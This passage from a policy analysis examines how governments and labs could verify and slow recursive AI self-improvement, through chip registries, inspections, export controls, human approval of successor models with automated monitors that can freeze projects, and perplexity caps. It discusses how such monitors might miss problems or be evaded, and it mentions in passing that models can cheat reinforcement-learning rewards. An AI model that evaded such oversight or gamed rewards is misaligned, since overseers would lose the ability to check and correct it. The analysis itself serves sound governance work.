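Cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour, so they know roughly how much each customer uses. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which no provider could overlook. But a customer could split the work among several providers under different names, and Google trains models in its own data centres. Providers also can't normally see what a customer's software is doing. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American providers identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it left office without completing the rule.

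Inspectors inside a data centre could count chips, compare electricity use with the owner's records and look for unexplained network connections. They could also read logs and interview staff, which is the most direct way to find out how much research AI is doing. Brakel notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. An American company might accept American inspectors, but it would be very reluctant to show its code to Chinese ones, and Chinese companies would be similarly reluctant to show theirs to Americans.

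Workload checks are meant to verify what the chips did without revealing the code to the other side. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the run, and an inspector would later repeat a randomly chosen part of the training to see whether the result matches the fingerprint. To keep the model secret, the inspector would have to do this on a computer that both sides trusted, and building one that neither side could tamper with is an unsolved engineering problem.

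A simpler check would measure the data passing between chips. Thousands of chips that train one large model exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers work in much smaller groups. An inspector could therefore spot a large training run without reading any code. But AI research agents use chips in nearly the same way as agents that work for customers. This check would detect when a company trained its next large model, but not the months of automated research that went into it.

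A limit on self-improvement would therefore be easiest to check once per generation, when the new model starts training. Even this check would fail if companies could improve models mainly through many small rounds of further training.

### US chip controls as a limit on training

The United States already has some power over the inputs to AI training. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls and has revised them several times.

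Chinese developers could get around US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

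These controls bind chipmakers, exporters and data-centre businesses that serve Chinese customers. They do not limit how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic uses at home, or how much AI research their models do. The controls can therefore slow AI self-improvement only at Chinese developers.

Chip controls could slow AI development considerably. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. But scarce chips also give Chinese researchers a stronger reason to find more efficient algorithms, which weaken any control based on chips.

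The Commerce Department could also use the licences to support verification, by requiring foreign buyers to register their chips, keep location checks on and admit inspectors. China would probably treat this as spying if only its own companies had to comply. A fairer bargain would give China more chips in exchange for inspections that American companies also accepted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

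### The case for a moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium want companies to stop before the self-improvement loop closes, and to resume only when researchers know how to keep control. They can cite the November warning from the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute. An unnecessary pause would delay the benefits of AI, but if a loop escapes human control, people may have no chance to correct the mistake.

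Waiting would also make a moratorium harder to enforce. In the middle row of the table, inspectors would have to find sites with 32,000 chips today, but sites with only 2,000 in a year and a half. This is a good reason to negotiate early, even for people who think the loop is still far from closing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement on limits that AI must never cross. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

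Ginns and colleagues reply that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and to a system of verification, and that no such agreement is in sight. Without one, the least careful companies would take the lead when the most careful stopped. The politics look equally difficult. Støre told the *Wall Street Journal* that he hears President Trump saying the only thing that matters is beating China.

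The objection from Ginns and colleagues holds for a ban on self-improvement itself, because none of the four methods could now show that a company had stopped using AI for research. It is weaker against a halt to very large training runs, which need so many chips that a registry and inspections could catch most violations, at least for the next year or two.

Arms control offers a precedent for banning only what the parties can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret programme.

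The test ban was also narrow, and the three countries kept testing underground for decades. A halt to large training runs would leave a similar gap, because companies could keep automating their research on the chips they already had. They might then make several years' worth of improvements in their algorithms and apply them all at once when the halt ended. To prevent this, the halt would also have to limit total research computing, which is the hardest part to verify.

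Many people in the AI industry want tools for slowing development to exist before anyone decides whether to use them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories of July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which asked for such tools. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing but also asked for practical solutions. A registry of new chips would be a cheap first step because few factories make them. The longer it is delayed, the more chips inspectors would later have to trace.

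## Proposed rules written for self-improving AI

A chip registry would show how much computing power a company has, but not whether AI is using that power to build better AI. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 deal with self-improvement more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology is trying to define when ordinary AI development becomes self-improvement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would require human approval for every new generation of models, and OpenAI would limit how capable models may become until safety methods catch up.

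### Where routine development ends

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on security risks from new technology, started a research programme on self-improving AI in August with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000, according to its *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Krystal Jackson, who leads the programme, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Jackson is right to ask about configurations as well as models, because the same model can be harmless when it fixes bugs for an engineer and risky when it can change training code and start experiments.

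The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* can serve as a test with three conditions:

1. An AI system improves "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code".
2. The change makes the system meaningfully more capable.
3. The improved version makes further improvements, so that the gains compound.

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent that cut the training time of language models by 1%, meets the first condition because it runs on such models itself. It does not meet the second because a 1% saving hardly makes a model more capable, so a regulator could treat this work as routine. But a hundred successive savings of 1% would cut training time by 63%, and the developer could use the time saved to train a much stronger model. The regulator would therefore have to assess the combined effect of the changes over a year or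 so instead of judging each change separately.

Suppose agents running on model A redesign a company's training process, and the resulting model B is much better at AI research. The company then uses B to do A's work. This meets all three conditions, even though engineers approved every step. The company might object that A improved B rather than itself, but a rule could prevent that argument by covering successors.

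The definition that Ginns and colleagues use covers successors, but only when AI makes the changes "without human involvement". That would exclude the work on B and everything that Anthropic or OpenAI is known to be doing. The Institute's definition would probably cover some of the two companies' work already. It suits light duties, such as keeping logs and reporting to a regulator, but heavier duties need a further threshold, such as a minimum share of research led by AI. The Chinese essay with five levels takes this approach.

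Any threshold of this kind would require companies to report frequently. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so a company could go from well below a threshold to well above it between two annual reports.

### Human approval for each new generation

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, has proposed a governance structure for a world without a moratorium. Ginns and colleagues, who described it in December 2026, argue that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible for it, and that self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions.

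Before a research project starts, the company's researchers would sort the actions they expect AI agents to take into tiers by risk. The agents could do routine work at full speed, but anything harder to reverse would need a person's approval:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Routine steps in a project | The AI agents, under constant monitoring |
| Changing how the company trains the next model, or the evaluations that judge it | People, after reading a written case |
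| Creating or promoting a successor model | People, in every case |
| Freezing a project | Any of the monitoring systems, without waiting for a person |
| Restarting a frozen project | Only a person from an external review panel |

Stopping is deliberately much easier than restarting, because a needless freeze wastes time, while a wrong decision to continue might be impossible to reverse. The company's managers could not lift a freeze, so they could not ignore a warning in order to keep up with a competitor.

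One of the monitoring systems would come from a different AI provider and report to the external panel, not to the developer. The panel would report to a new government body and could bypass the company's board. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the board, which has no duty to tell the government anything. The Centre's proposal would also keep a copy of the project's records outside the company, so the panel could check the company's account of an incident.

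Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems had done in real experiments. The safeguards stopped three of the five before they took effect. That is a modest result, given that the designers ran the test themselves and already knew about these kinds of behaviour. A paper exercise can show whether somebody has the authority to act, but not how often the monitors would miss a problem or whether the panel would withstand pressure from a company losing money. A better test would use real agents in a simulated AI company, like the one the UK AI Security Institute built to look for sabotage.

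### What the structure would cost

The panel itself would be cheap. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, so three seats take 15. At the $250,000 per person assumed earlier for CAISI, they would cost $3.75 million a year. Even if such specialists cost four times as much, the annual total would be less than a company spending $10 billion on AI over three years spends in two days.

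False alarms could waste far more time. Suppose the agents on a project take a million actions a day, the monitors wrongly freeze the project once every 100,000 actions, and the panel needs two hours to lift each freeze. The project would stop for two hours after every 2.4 hours of work, losing about 45% of its time. With one false alarm per million actions, it would lose about 8%. The company would have a strong reason to ask for less sensitive monitors, and a panel that kept lifting needless freezes might stop looking closely at new ones.

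Human approval would also take up more of the schedule as research gets faster. Anthropic has already adopted a simple rule of this kind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

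If a company takes four months to develop each model, a 14-day wait adds about 12% to that time. If AI cut development to four weeks, the same wait would add 50%. The company could not go through more than 26 generations a year, however fast its research became. A fixed wait therefore slows a runaway loop much more than it slows today's research, which is what a safety rule should do. The wait limits how often a new model takes over the research, but it does not limit how much better each model is than the last. It is also useful only if somebody examines the new model in that time, and METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic.

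### The law it would need

A company is unlikely to let outsiders decide when its research may restart while its competitors carry on. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that even the monitor from another provider assumes a company that is willing, or legally obliged, to accept it. A law that imposed the whole structure would have to do several things:

- cover models that a company uses only internally
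- make it an offence to restart a frozen project without the panel's consent
- require another AI company to supply the second monitor, and protect the trade secrets that the monitor sees
- decide who appoints and pays the panel
- give the panel a deadline for each decision, and give the company a right of appeal

None of the laws in force in the United States, the EU or the UK does all this. The SAFE Act comes closest among the American bills, because its clause on meaningful human oversight could support a rule about approving successors. It would still need new text to give an outside panel the sole power to restart a project.

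American courts might object to a private panel with that much power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding hours and wages for others. The panel's members would not be the company's competitors, but they would still be private people exercising a government power. It would be safer to let the new government body supervise the panel and overrule it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule FINRA. An administration could then overrule the panel to help a favoured company, so the law would need to make the government body publish its reasons whenever it overrules the panel.

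### Perplexity as a speed limit

The third proposal would slow AI development whether people or AI systems do the research. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for it, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

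They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

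perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here falls from 1.39 to 0.92.

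OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. The typical probability that models gave the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. A small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what models can do, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss.

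Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a limit on perplexity would restrain the main source of progress. Unlike a compute threshold, it would still work as algorithms improve, because better algorithms lower perplexity. A developer can also track the loss during pre-training and stop a run before anyone uses the model.

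### A stronger model with the same perplexity

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. It leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the measured loss by altering their training or the test format, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

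The Japanese site oaoage collected Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.90 would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. It would have banned GPT-4.5, which was weaker than both o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning explains much of this, because it makes the finished model more capable without changing the loss of the pre-trained model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

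The gap is even wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow development. The study covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less than that, because companies would move staff and chips from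 pre-training to unrestricted methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

Halving the speed would still be a large effect, and Ivanov suggests it might be the right amount. Kaplan's third objection is more serious because it concerns the kind of progress that would continue. Kaplan warns that relying more heavily on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a high score by cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then use them all at once when the limit loosened.

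Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But the speedup is the hardest of these to measure. METR, with unusually good access, would not have been surprised by a speedup factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

### Making the scores comparable

A common limit also requires companies to measure loss on the same scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.80 at the other, and only the trends are comparable. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss even on the same text.

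A regulator could solve most of this by testing every pre-trained model on secret text written after the model's training data ended, and by adjusting for differences in how models split text into tokens. Ivanov tested the open models this way, though not on secret text, and got much the same result with code, web pages and other kinds of text. The regulator would need access to the pre-trained models, which companies rarely release.

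Even then, a company could manipulate the score. If a model assigns zero probability to even one token that occurs, the product in the formula is zero and the perplexity is infinite. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would pass any limit on perplexity however capable it was. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

### What a regulator would have to do

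| Rule | What the regulator needs to know | When it has to act | How a company could evade the rule in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards once development counts as self-improvement | How much of the research AI does, and how far its small gains add up | Before the improved model starts on the next one | Staff honestly regard each project as routine |
| Human approval for each successor | Whether researchers put actions in the right tier, and what caused each freeze | Within hours for a freeze, and within days for a successor | The company improves one model in many small updates and never thinks of any as a successor |
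| Limit on perplexity | The pre-trained model's score on a text it has never seen | Before a training run crosses the limit | The company finds that reinforcement learning works better and moves its effort there |

The time available for review could shrink quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less. If two years of progress took three months, a two-week review of a successor would delay what used to be almost four months of progress. Officials would be under strong pressure to approve successors without examining them properly. The Centre's structure deals with this best, because software handles urgent stops and people decide only whether to restart.

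A limit on perplexity leaves more time, but less than it used to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.06 below its current loss in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. The trend is based on only 13 models and a small amount of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change in slope may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

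Good-faith evasion is harder to prevent than cheating because nobody has anything to hide. Suppose a safety team trains a small model to detect dishonest answers and discovers a method that halves the cost of training. If the team building the next frontier model adopts the method, AI development speeds up even though everyone described their work truthfully.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but they want to leave companies free to use their other chips for safety research and for serving outside users. They would therefore exempt some narrow kinds of work and count uncertain cases as capabilities research, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage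 than wrongly exempting an important one. Their limit would cover reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity would not.

The proposed rules also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. That is sensible if chips are the main bottleneck in AI research. But if better thinking can replace many experiments, agents could find important algorithms with few chips, and a limit based on computing power would not cover that work.

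A regulator could also use the measurements to decide when a company needs approval. Any model whose loss was more than 0.02 below that of the last approved model could count as a successor, even if the company called it an update. This rule alone would have missed the change from GPT-4o to o3, so it would need a second trigger, such as a rise of five points on a capability index. If either trigger applied, the company would have to get approval before the new model did any research.
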